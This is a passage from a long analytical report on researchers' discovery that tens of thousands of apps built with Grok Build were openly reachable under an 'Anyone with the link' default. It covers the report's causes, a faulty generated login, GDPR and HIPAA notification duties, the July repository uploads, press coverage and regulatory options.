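Another possibility is that the employees used personal accounts, which would have had the same default as any customer's. Claroc could see what was in an app but not necessarily what kind of account had published it. SpaceXSI also spoke of its own employees, which may not include those of X, a sister company. Finally, the default may have failed in one of the places where Grok offers its access controls, which according to Basenor are the web, phones and the command-line tool.

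The public evidence does not favour any of these explanations, and different apps may have different ones. Finding 24 apps also does not show that the employee default usually failed, because Claroc could recognise a staff app only if it could open the app. If employees had published 500 apps and kept 476 of them at "Only you", Claroc would still have found 24. SpaceXSI could clarify which explanation applies to each of the 24 by releasing the app's publication date, account type and any changes to its access setting.

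### What a private default would do

Claroc also shared a test app from ChatGPT. henry reports that the app's address could end up in passive DNS archives, like a Grok address. But ChatGPT's sharing panel defaulted to "Only me", so a stranger who found the address could not open the app.

This comparison is useful because the addresses were equally easy to find and the default made the difference. But it covers only one app and doesn't show how many ChatGPT users later switch to a more open setting, so it can't establish that ChatGPT apps as a whole are less exposed than Grok apps.

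The main argument for a private default is that people notice when it is the wrong setting. If someone publishes a game and leaves it at "Only you", the first friend who tries the link will complain, and the creator can fix it in a few seconds. A customer list that is open by mistake still works for everyone who is supposed to use it, so nobody complains and it can stay open for months.

Changing the default would inconvenience people who want their apps to be public. Claroc estimated that about one in ten open apps held internal or sensitive content, so roughly nine creators would have to make an extra choice for each one the default might protect. This inconvenience is small, and SpaceXSI could reduce it by having Grok suggest a setting to suit the app. Grok has just written the code, so it can usually distinguish a driving game from a staff list. SpaceXSI could also leave the setting blank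 and require every creator to choose.

The company had heard this argument before from Cantina, a security firm that had examined the Grok Build command-line tool. Cantina argued that few people open the settings, so an agent's default behaviour is "effectively its policy". It was writing about data collection, and the controls for turning that off had worked. The access setting is easier to find because it is on the publishing screen rather than a settings page, but the reasoning still applies to anyone who accepts the default.

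In May 2026, nearly three months before Grok Build's launch, researchers also told Axios that some vibe-coding tools made apps public unless users changed the setting. SpaceXSI therefore repeated a known mistake when it released Grok Build to every plan in August.

Some apps would still be exposed under a private default. An app for one person's own use would stay private, but someone who wants to share with colleagues would still have to pick an option, and "Anyone with the link" takes less work than inviting two hundred people. Shared ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google search results in 2025 even though their owners had to tick a box first. People can misunderstand the options they choose from, so the wording matters too.

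On Grok, "Anyone with the link" means anyone who finds the address. A label such as "Anyone on the internet, even without an invitation" would be more accurate, though clumsier.

### Is it a vulnerability?

24 Канал called the problem a vulnerability, and Dent called it a flaw. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok Build coding agent is leaking a serious amount*, blamed default options. The French developer site Developpez.com stressed in *L'agent de codage Grok Build divulgue une multitude d'informations confidentielles* (2026) that the exposure involved only a passive listing of addresses, not a break-in.

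Calling the problem a vulnerability rather than a user's mistake affects who is expected to act. A software maker has to fix a vulnerability in its product, but it can tell users to change a setting they chose wrongly.

Claroc found no vulnerability in Grok's access setting in the narrow sense of a flaw that lets someone do what the software is supposed to prevent. Strangers were blocked when the setting was "Only you" and had access only when it was "Anyone with the link".

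Security specialists often use the word "vulnerability" more broadly. The US standards agency NIST includes exploitable weaknesses in a system's procedures and internal controls as well as in its code. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of mistakes that lead to vulnerabilities, has an entry for insecure defaults. By these standards, Grok Build has a vulnerability, at least when a creator puts confidential data into an app and accepts the default sharing setting.

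The case for blaming the design is stronger because users who knew the phrase "Anyone with the link" from services such as Google Docs would have expected more privacy than Grok provided. A Google Docs link has a long random string in its path, and a DNS lookup reveals only that somebody visited docs.google.com, so a stranger needs the link itself. Grok used the same phrase but put the random string in the hostname, where DNS lookups expose it.

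Meta accepted this kind of criticism in October. In a post about Muse, reproduced by Popular AI, David Singleton called the discovery of shared links through passive DNS a "design flaw". The same term suits Grok Build. "Vulnerability" is defensible, but it may lead readers to think that intruders got past a barrier, or that users can leave their apps open until a patch arrives. "User error" is worse because it leaves out what the screen showed the user.

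SpaceXSI could make the label roughly true by adding a long random string to the path of each app's address, as long as the server refused the page and its data to anyone without that string. It should keep the separate hostnames, because browsers separate stored data by hostname. If all Grok apps were at grok.me, a malicious game might be able to read data that a hospital's app had saved in the same browser. Links that people had already shared would stop working unless SpaceXSI exempted the older apps, which are the ones already exposed.

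### Has SpaceXSI changed the default?

On 12 November, Popular AI could not confirm a general change to the default. By 6 December, no news reports had turned up of such a change, new wording for the options or a new address format. This is weak evidence that nothing changed, because a company can alter a publishing screen without announcing it.

SpaceXSI announced a similar change in July, after complaints that the command-line tool was uploading users' files. The company said the early beta had kept users' data by default, and Willison quotes its announcement: "Based on your feedback, we changed this." SpaceXSI disabled the uploads and released the tool's source code, and Musk promised to delete everything the tool had collected.

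That precedent makes a silent change in November a little less likely, since the company would have had good news to report. But in July the company was taking users' files itself and could hardly blame them. In November it was arguing that creators control who sees their apps, so announcing a new default might have looked like an admission that the old one was wrong.

The simplest way to check the default is to publish a harmless app from a new account and record which sharing option is already selected. A tester should repeat this in the phone apps and with several new accounts, on both free and paid plans. Companies often give a new screen to some users before others, the default could differ between plans, and an existing account might show the user's last choice. Dated help pages or release notes would show when SpaceXSI made the change, if it made one.

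The sources describe the sharing options differently. The company's August post listed "the whole internet" as a choice, while Claroc saw "Invited users" instead. Basenor described private, team and public access. SpaceXSI may have revised the options between August and November, or the posts may have described the same options loosely. Without screenshots from before 10 November, someone could easily mistake an old difference for a response to Claroc.

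Researchers could also repeat Claroc's scan on hostnames that first appeared after a suspected change. In the original study, about 11 in every 200 live apps required a sign-in. If 60 out of 200 new apps did, chance could not explain the increase. Publicity might explain it rather than a new default, because people who had read about the exposure would be more careful whatever the default was.

### The login that admitted everyone

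Changing the default would leave another fault unfixed. In the customer list that Grok built for Claroc's imaginary four-person sales team, the login added every visitor to the team before checking whether they were a member, so every visitor passed the check.

A correct team login checks whether the visitor's account is on the owner's list of members and refuses anyone who isn't. Grok's code authenticated visitors through Google or X, but its membership check could never refuse anyone. The researchers signed in with an uninvited Google account, changed one record and deleted another. The login might have let the sales manager see who had deleted a customer, but it would not have prevented the deletion.

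The mistake may come from creating a record for each new user at the first sign-in, which is common and harmless on websites that anyone can join. In an app for a team of four, this is wrong if everyone in the user table counts as a team member. A programmer reviewing the code would have a fair chance of noticing the problem. A vibe coder would probably test the app by asking the four colleagues to sign in. All four would succeed, so the test wouldn't reveal that outsiders could join too.

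Opening the app in a private browser window while signed out would not reveal the fault either, because the visitor would see a login screen and might conclude that outsiders could not get in. According to Cornelißen, Claroc advises organisations to test logins with an outside account, which the app should refuse.

The faulty login could also undermine a safer default. If SpaceXSI made "Only you" the starting option, the sales manager would have to change it so that the other three could use the app. "Anyone with the link" would seem reasonable, because the team login appears to keep strangers out. "Invited users" would be much safer, because Grok's own server should then turn strangers away before they reach the faulty code. The publishing screen could warn creators about this difference when they are most likely to rely on the faulty login.

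Claroc's result comes from a single app, and Grok may write different code if given the same request again. Nobody has published an estimate of how many Grok apps have this fault. Cornelißen recalls an earlier case of the same general problem, in which vibe-coded apps used the database service Supabase without the necessary access rules.

By 6 December, no report had turned up that SpaceXSI had fixed the login, and the company's reported statement does not mention it. A fix would need to cover both new and existing apps. For new apps, SpaceXSI could give Grok better instructions, or supply a tested membership check that uses the "Invited users" list, so that Grok would not have to write one for each app. Existing apps would keep the faulty code until SpaceXSI or their owners replaced it.

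One successful retest would not prove that the first part had worked. If Grok made the mistake in one build out of ten, a tester would need to check 29 builds to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. SpaceXSI could automate the test by having an uninvited account try to read, edit and delete made-up records in every build.

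## Notifying affected users and organisations

A safer default or a repaired login would help people who publish apps in future, but owners whose apps were already open on 10 November first had to learn that strangers could find those apps. Claroc told some of these owners, but no public record has been found of SpaceXSI telling any of them.

### Who told whom

By the time Claroc published its disclosure, it had begun writing to the organisations it could identify, according to Radar Digital. 24 Канал's *Вразливість Grok Build призвела до витоку внутрішніх даних SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that some of them quickly restricted access, but doesn't give a number.

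Januschewsky, citing the news site The Decoder, writes that SpaceXSI did not commit to contacting the affected creators. It may have contacted them later. The coverage up to 13 November mentions no email, in-app message, status-page entry or post on X from the company warning creators. If it had emailed thousands of people, somebody would probably have posted a screenshot, but a message to a few dozen hospitals and contractors could easily have stayed private.

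After an outage at its Memphis computing centre on 3 September, the company apologised on X and recorded the incident on a status page, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). These public channels suit an outage because users notice that Grok has stopped working and look for the reason. The owner of an open app notices nothing, so a warning has to be sent to them directly.

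A warning inside Grok, next to the app it concerned, would be much easier to believe than Claroc's messages. An unexpected email from an unfamiliar security firm claiming that patient data is online looks a lot like phishing or a sales pitch, and a cautious administrator might delete it.

### Creators, organisations and the people in the data

The creators of open apps are the easiest group for SpaceXSI to reach. People build and publish these apps inside Grok, as SpaceXAI described in August, so the company can match each app to an account and message its owner. Even if each of the 35,578 open apps had a different creator, notifying them all would be a small mailing for a company of this size. Most recipients would have made a game or a calculator and could ignore the message.

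The organisations that creators work for are harder to find. A work email address on the account or a company domain attached to the app would identify many of them. If a nurse signed up with a personal email address, the account would not identify the hospital, although the app itself might show its name.

Notifying the organisation as well as the app's creator is important because an employee who has put a patient list online by mistake may be tempted to close the app and say nothing. The hospital's privacy officer would then never assess the exposure, and the patients would never learn of it.

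SpaceXSI often cannot identify the people in the data. A page may give a patient's initials, bed number and laboratory values, which identify the patient only to someone with the hospital's records. Even when a page gives a full name and email address, the company can't easily tell whether the person is a patient, a relative or a test entry. The hospital can, and can also answer the patient's questions about what the page showed.

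The contractor's timesheet app is a partial exception because it listed its 18 users. Those employees needed to know quickly, because only they could say where else they had used the exposed passwords.

### Duties under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. A hospital that keeps a patient list is the controller of that list, and a company that only hosts it is a processor.

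The law defines a personal data breach as a security breach that leads to, among other things, the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data. This includes accidents, even if nobody broke in. Cornelißen therefore treats personal data in an open Grok app as a breach that the controller must assess.

Under Article 33, the controller must report a breach to its data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It need not report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk, but it must record it. The report describes what happened, roughly how many people and records the breach affects, the likely consequences and what the controller is doing about them. A controller that doesn't yet know all this can report in stages, and one that misses the deadline must explain why.

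The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, says in its guidelines that a controller is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A controller that receives a report may investigate briefly before it is considered aware.

Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people whose data was breached, without undue delay, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It does not have to do this if the data was encrypted or if it has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

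A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay after becoming aware of it, and may not wait to assess whether the risk is serious.

SpaceXSI would normally be the processor for a customer's app, at least for hosting the data. If it also used the data for its own purposes, such as training models, it would be a controller for that use, whatever its contract said. The creator's employer is usually the controller, even if the employee never asked permission to use Grok. Private individuals can also be controllers, although the law exempts purely personal and household activities. The EU's Court of Justice held in the Lindqvist case in 2003 that publishing other people's data on the open internet falls outside that exemption, so a volunteer who puts a tennis club's member list into an open app can't rely on it.

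SpaceXSI could reasonably defend itself against blame for the exposure by arguing that its servers followed the creator's access setting, so its own security never failed. That argument is a weaker reason for not telling the hospital, because strangers could read the hospital's data either way. The date SpaceXSI became aware of the exposure is harder to establish. It knew by 9 November if Claroc's private messages included the hospital app's address, and otherwise on 10 November at the earliest.

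SpaceXSI is the controller of any personal data it put in the staff apps for its own business, such as its sales contacts. X would be the controller of what X employees published, with SpaceXSI as the host. If SpaceXSI read Claroc's first message on Sunday 8 November and the GDPR applied to the data, its 72-hour reporting deadline was Wednesday 11 November. It may well have had nothing to report, because a list of business accounts is mostly information about companies, which the GDPR does not protect, and exposing a salesperson's work address carries little risk.

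Advertisers may still have expected X to notify them. 24 Канал says the exposed material included four active advertising accounts as well as the proposals. Whether X had to tell those clients would depend largely on its contracts with them.

### Duties under HIPAA

In the United States, the HIPAA Breach Notification Rule covers health data held by "covered entities", which are health insurers, clearinghouses and most healthcare providers. Their "business associates", the companies that handle health data for them, have their own duties.

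HIPAA presumes that an impermissible disclosure of readable patient data is a breach. To avoid notifying anyone, a hospital must show a low probability that the disclosure compromised the data. It must consider at least how sensitive and identifiable the data is, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk.

The hospital must tell affected patients without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 calendar days after discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must notify the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) at the same time. For smaller breaches, it has until 60 days after the end of the calendar year to notify HHS. If more than 500 residents of one state are affected, the hospital must also tell prominent media outlets there.

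HIPAA protects a much narrower range of data than the GDPR. It would probably not cover the hospital group's list of 3,500 employees, because it excludes records that a hospital holds as an employer. The GDPR covers the data a hospital controls about its staff as well as its patients.

SpaceXSI could be a business associate without having agreed to it. HHS's guidance on cloud computing says that a provider storing patient data for a hospital is one even if they have no contract saying so. The guidance makes some allowance for a provider that didn't know what a customer had stored, but HHS expects the provider to act once it finds out. Without a contract, a hospital that put patient data into Grok would itself have made an impermissible disclosure, before any stranger opened the app.

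A business associate has up to 60 days to tell the hospital about a breach, and the hospital's own 60 days to notify patients normally start when it is told. If SpaceXSI discovered a breach on 8 November and both used their full 60 days, patients could learn of it as late as 8 March 2027. If Claroc tells a hospital first, that hospital's 60 days start then.

### A hospital that learns on 10 November

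Suppose a ward manager publishes a handover list for 640 patients on 1 September and leaves access set to "Anyone with the link". Claroc's email arrives on the morning of Tuesday 10 November. By 11:00 the hospital's security team has opened the page from outside the hospital's network and recognised real patients on it.

| Who must hear | If the hospital is in the EU | If the hospital is in the US |
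|---|---|---|
| The authority | By 11:00 on Friday 13 November 2026 | By 9 January 2027 |
| The patients | Without undue delay, if the risk to them is high | Without unreasonable delay, by 9 January 2027 at the latest |
| The media | No general duty | By 9 January 2027, if more than 500 of the patients live in one state |

If the breach affected 40 patients instead of 640, the European dates would stay the same. The American hospital could wait until 1 March 2027 to tell HHS, but would still have to tell the patients by 9 January. State law can set much earlier deadlines. California requires its licensed hospitals to tell both the patients and the state health department within 15 business days, a deadline that would fall in the first week of December.

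The American notification period may also have started earlier. Under HIPAA, it runs from the day the hospital knew of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence, and a staff member's knowledge generally counts as the hospital's. If a colleague of the ward manager had noticed on 2 November that the list opened without a login, the 60 days would run from then.

Either hospital can quickly set the app to "Only you", but it needs SpaceXSI's records to find out who read the list between 1 September and 10 November. It needs three things from those records: when the manager published the app, every change to its access setting, and each request for the page or its data, with the time, IP address and amount of data sent. It also needs a log of edits, because a stranger may have been able to change a patient's entry as well as read it.

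If those logs showed access only from the hospital's own network and one visit from Claroc, the American hospital could argue that the probability of compromise was low, especially with Claroc's written assurance that it had kept no copy. On the same evidence, the European hospital might decide that the patients were not at high risk. If an unknown address had downloaded all 640 records on 3 October, both hospitals would have to tell the patients.

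If SpaceXSI's logs cover only the last 30 days, the 40 days from 1 September to 10 October would remain unexplained, and the American hospital, which has the burden of proof, would probably have to notify everyone. The hospital should therefore ask SpaceXSI on the first day to preserve its logs, even if it needs another week to work out what else to request. The GDPR requires a processor's contract to include help with breach notification, which a European customer could cite when asking for help. It is unclear from the coverage how long SpaceXSI keeps access logs or whether it has offered them to anyone.

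### What a notice should tell creators

A notice could do part of the work itself by listing the creator's published apps, with each app's current access setting. It should send people to the settings inside Grok rather than ask them to log in through a link, because criminals could imitate the message. It could then give these instructions:

1. Go through every published app, including old prototypes, and note what data each one holds.
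2. Set anything with internal or personal data to "Only you" or "Invited users". Record the old setting and the time of the change, and don't delete the app yet, because the organisation may need it as evidence.
3. Open the app's address in a private browser window while signed out. Neither the page nor its data should load.
4. Try again with an account that nobody has invited, in case the app's login admits everyone.
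5. Replace any password or key that was in the app, and tell its users to change it wherever else they used it.
6. Check for records that somebody has added, changed or deleted.
7. Ask SpaceXSI for the access logs, and tell whoever handles data protection at work on the same day.

The first four steps would take a few minutes for someone with one app. Finding the passwords can take longer, because they may be in the script rather than on the page. Cornelißen reports that Claroc advises organisations to search their apps' scripts for names, email addresses and passwords.

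Claroc also advises organisations to find out which AI app builders their staff use, search passive DNS data for those builders' domains and open the results in a private window. This is laborious for Grok because a search under grok.me returns more than forty thousand hostnames, many of them four random words, and a company would have to open strangers' apps to find its own. The company's DNS logs, if it keeps them, would give a much shorter list, because they show which grok.me addresses people on its network have looked up.

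### The repository uploads of July 2026

Four months before Claroc's study, the company had to tell users about a different exposure, in which it had collected the data itself. On Saturday 11 July, a researcher using the name cereblab published evidence that the Grok Build command-line tool was copying developers' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. The tool did this by default, according to The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users*.

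In one test, Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes a user who ran it in a home directory and saw it upload SSH keys, which give access to other computers, along with documents, photos, videos and a password manager's database.

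When Cantina turned off all the agent's tools, Grok Build still uploaded the repository. Cantina's *Every agent will have a grok build moment* explains that a separate collector ran alongside the model and packed up the project's files and their history. The upload therefore included a password that a developer had deleted from the code months earlier. The OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets*, an incident entry with an AI-written summary, says the tool uploaded repositories even when users had told it not to open certain files. The separate collector may explain this too, because such an instruction would reach only the model.

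The company stopped the uploads with a switch on its servers, so users didn't have to install anything. It did not announce this at first. Most people learned of the change when a developer, Peter Dedene, noticed a new entry called disable_codebase_upload in his settings and asked about it publicly. The company later said it had turned off retention on 12 July and started deleting what it had collected.

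On Monday 13 July, SpaceXSI said that it never kept code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements. Musk promised on X that all user data uploaded before then would be "completely and utterly deleted". On 15 July the company published the tool's source code, including the collector. It also launched a bug bounty. Cantina, which sells security reviews of AI agents, praised the response as a model for the industry.

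The company quickly stopped the uploads for every user, but it was less good at telling people whether they were affected. The accounts of July describe public posts and no individual notices, so a developer who had used the tool could not tell from the announcement whether a particular repository was in the company's storage. Cantina published instructions for checking the tool's logs on the user's own machine and then querying the storage service to see whether it still recognises the archives. The query works with the user's own login, so the company could presumably have matched archives to accounts and written to their owners.

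About two hours after the announcement, the service still recognised some of the archives. Cantina could not retrieve any code from them and had not shown that the deletion had failed. Axios noted that customers had no obvious way to verify the deletion, and that the company had not made clear how many people were affected or whether anyone had looked at their code. Developers whose repositories contained passwords or keys might have to replace those credentials even if the archives had been deleted.

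## Reactions of customers, the press and regulators

Customers' reactions are hard to trace, because an organisation that learned its Grok app was open could close it in a minute without saying so publicly. The only reaction on record comes from 24 Канал, which reported that some of the organisations Claroc warned quickly restricted access. No statement from a named customer, business partner or app creator has been found, nor any report of an organisation abandoning Grok Build or restricting its staff's use of it.

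Customers' public silence doesn't mean they were indifferent. Cornelißen notes that Claroc does not name the 30 outside organisations whose data it found. A journalist can't ask an unnamed hospital for comment, and a hospital that spoke up would lose its anonymity. If a construction company banned Grok Build in mid-November, outsiders could not tell whether it was one of the 30 or was just reacting to the news.

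Tesla is a partial exception, because henry names it as the source of the service-centre scorecard. henry also points out that Tesla, unlike SpaceX, has not merged with the maker of Grok. It is unclear how naming Tesla fits with Cornelißen's remark about names. Tesla's name may have been visible in a screenshot, or Claroc may have treated Musk's companies differently from the rest. 凤凰网 and Radar Digital don't mention Tesla, so the detail needs confirmation. It is also unclear whether Tesla has commented, or who at the service centre published the scorecard.

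### How the story spread

Claroc published its disclosure on Tuesday 10 November, and the technology press reported it the next day. Dent's article appeared on Engadget at 12:35 UTC. 24 Канал published a Ukrainian version four hours later, and Punto Informatico covered the story in Italian in *Grok Build svela dati riservati (anche quelli di SpaceXSI)*. On 12 November, Chinese and German outlets covered it, and Radar Digital ran it in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Developpez.com covered it in French around 14 November.

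Much of the press coverage repeated other outlets' reporting. 24 Канал relied on Engadget, Januschewsky took part of the account from The Decoder, and Popular AI credited The Next Web for SpaceXSI's position and Cybernews for details of the hospital data.

Popular AI, 凤凰网, Radar Digital and Januschewsky all reported SpaceXSI's statement disputing part of the story. Radar Digital put the company's objection directly under the headline and Claroc's reply further down. Januschewsky quoted the statement mainly to argue against it.

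### Who or what got the blame

Dent wrote of a "flaw", which 24 Канал's later retelling described as an error that let outsiders open private apps. Readers of that version would have thought the apps' access protection had failed.

Fadilpašić and Cornelißen both blamed the default. Januschewsky compared Grok to a hotel that gives every guest a room number and leaves the doors unlocked unless guests know to lock them. Januschewsky admitted the comparison is imperfect, and it leaves out the passive DNS archives, which work like a public list of the occupied rooms. Still, Claroc's tests support blaming the default rather than the links.

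Careless users got little of the blame, although SpaceXSI's statement implied they were at fault. henry came closest to blaming them, mocking people who keep passwords and medical results in vibe-coded apps, but was harsher about Grok for making them public. The company's own advertising also weakens the case against users, because it is hard to reconcile with the company's claim in November that the number of steps was a safeguard. Benji Taylor's X post announcing the app builder on 28 July, which Popular AI reproduces, promoted the ability to publish apps "instantly". The post had 696,000 views.

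Press coverage most often focused on the irony of SpaceXSI being exposed by its own tool. Punto Informatico mentioned SpaceXSI's data in brackets at the end of its headline for ironic effect, and 凤凰网 wrote that SpaceXSI had put its secrets on the web. This angle is accurate and gives readers a reason to care about an access setting, but it doesn't explain why the apps were open.

The headline of Laurente-Ticong (2026), *35,000 Grok Apps Accessible Without Login, Researchers Fin*, gave only what Claroc had measured, which made it less dramatic but more accurate than a headline assigning blame.

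Several outlets, including Engadget, TechRadar and Developpez.com, also called the product a coding agent. That description suits the Grok Build command-line tool better than the app builder. A developer who remembered the July uploads could easily have concluded that the command-line tool was leaking code again.

### Where headlines went beyond the study

Some headlines and summaries claimed more than Claroc had found.

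| Outlet or author | Headline or summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IBTimes UK | Grok's apps "went offline" | SpaceXSI removed the 24 staff apps. Claroc said other users' apps stayed up. |
| henry | Pay and performance data from SpaceX and Tesla was all exposed | henry's list of examples has one Tesla scorecard and no SpaceX pay data. |
| 24 Канал | Outsiders could open private apps | In Claroc's tests, "Only you" kept strangers out. |
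| Cornelißen | 95% of the web apps published with Grok were open | The figure covers only live apps that Claroc could find. |
| Dent | Data leaked from thousands of users | About 3,600 open apps had internal or sensitive content, but only 650 to 800 held private data. |

The IBTimes UK headline could do the most harm, because a hospital administrator who read that the apps had gone offline might decide there was nothing left to check. Cornelißen's error matters less, because the article gives the correct base in its first paragraph.

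Several headlines used the word "leak", which suggests that somebody took the data, though nobody has established this. Radar Digital warned readers that not all of the 35,578 open apps contained confidential data.

IBTimes UK adds in a photo caption that researchers reported more sensitive data on Grok than on the rival builders Lovable, Bolt and Replit. Without knowing how the researchers counted sensitive data on each platform, readers cannot tell whether Grok's users were less careful or the definition of "sensitive" was broader.

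### Specialists' comments

Few independent experts have commented. Januschewsky, a consultant with a certification in AI management who advises small businesses, sides with Claroc and argues that extra publishing steps only give people more time to stop paying attention. Januschewsky is also a declared critic of Musk. No security researcher without ties to Claroc is known to have confirmed the findings, defended Grok's design or criticised the study. A repeat of the scan by a second firm would be better evidence than more expert comment.

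Making sites public by default suits personal homepages, but it is a poor choice for the internal utilities and business dashboards that SpaceXSI also advertised Grok Build for. The design still has a reasonable defence, though nobody prominent seems to have made it. Tools for publishing websites often make them public by default, and someone who clicks "Publish" in such a tool expects strangers to be able to visit. GitHub Pages, for instance, normally puts a site on the open web even when its code is in a private repository.

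### Regulators and legislators

By 6 December, no public record had been found of any authority opening an investigation into the open Grok apps or commenting on them. This holds for data protection authorities in Ireland, the UK and the rest of Europe, for US federal agencies and state attorneys general, and for legislators. The lack of a record is weak evidence that they did nothing, because authorities often make inquiries for months before announcing anything.

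An existing Irish case shows how long a regulator can take to act publicly. In February 2026, as Januschewsky recalls, Ireland's data protection authority opened a large inquiry into X over sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok. The inquiry, which is unrelated to Grok Build, opened about six weeks after the images caused an outcry in early January. Less than four weeks passed between Claroc's study and 6 December.

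Januschewsky treats the images and the open apps as one pattern, in which Musk's AI companies release products before thinking them through. This may be a fair criticism of management, but the cases raise different legal questions, so a finding in the Irish inquiry would not settle whether Grok Build's default was lawful.

In Europe, the obvious rule to apply is Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design and by default. It requires that personal data not be made accessible by default to an indefinite number of people without the individual's intervention. An access screen with "Anyone with the link" preselected looks like a clear breach.

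Article 25 would be hard to enforce against SpaceXSI over customers' apps, because it binds controllers, and the controller of a customer's app is usually the customer. The law only encourages software makers to design products that let controllers comply. A hospital that accepted Grok's default could therefore be in breach of the article even though the company that chose the default was not. An authority could more easily act against SpaceXSI under Article 32, whose security duties also bind processors, or over the staff apps, for which SpaceXSI or X is itself the controller. The maximum fine under either article is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

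In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Frostwire, the maker of a file-sharing app, because the app's default settings were likely to make people share the photos and documents on their phones without realising it. Frostwire settled and agreed to stop using such defaults. That case involved no break-in, so the FTC would not need one to act against SpaceXSI. Its case against SpaceXSI would be weaker, though, because Frostwire's app started sharing as soon as the user had installed and set it up, whereas a Grok creator has to click "Publish".

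Breaches of health data may become public later, because the Department of Health and Human Services lists those affecting 500 or more people on its website. A hospital that Claroc warned in November could still report in January, so the lack of a listing in early December would be weak evidence that no such breach occurred. The case of the single intensive-care patient is too small to be listed, but the 3,784 medical exams in IBTimes UK's headline might be if they came from at least 500 patients of an American healthcare provider rather than from an employer's staff records.

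Securities regulators have the least reason to act on what is known. As a listed company, Tesla has to tell investors about material incidents, but one involving a bonus list for 22 technicians is very unlikely to be material.

One of the two exposed items that involved the government more directly was X's confidential advertising proposal to a US federal agency. The coverage does not name the agency, and no official response to the exposure has been found. The proposal was X's document, so the agency had little reason to respond publicly unless the proposal contained something the agency had supplied in confidence.

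The other was the Navy contractor data, which could be more serious, but the headline does not describe it. The Hacker News confirms only that some of the 30 organisations worked in defence. US defence contractors must report incidents affecting certain sensitive information to the Pentagon within 72 hours. Those reports are not public, so the Navy could know about the exposure without anyone outside hearing of it.

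### What the staff apps add to the case

The 24 staff apps were a tiny part of what Claroc found but got a large share of the headlines. They show that people working for Grok's maker and its sister company also published internal material openly, but not why. These people were not necessarily experts on the product. The known examples are mostly sales and advertising documents, and a salesperson at X may know no more about DNS than a hospital administrator. The apps are not evidence that the engineers who designed the publishing screen misunderstood it. Even so, easy access to the product team was evidently not enough to prevent the problem.

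Januschewsky goes further, writing that if a company can't protect its own sales documents, no penetration test is needed to see how seriously it takes data protection. This is too strong, because twenty-four apps published by individual employees reveal little about how SpaceXSI protects its servers or its customers' accounts, which a penetration test would examine.

All 24 apps were set so that strangers could open them. SpaceXSI could have concluded that its employees wanted this, but it took the apps down. So for its own documents, the company did not treat an open access setting as proof that the creator meant to make the contents public.
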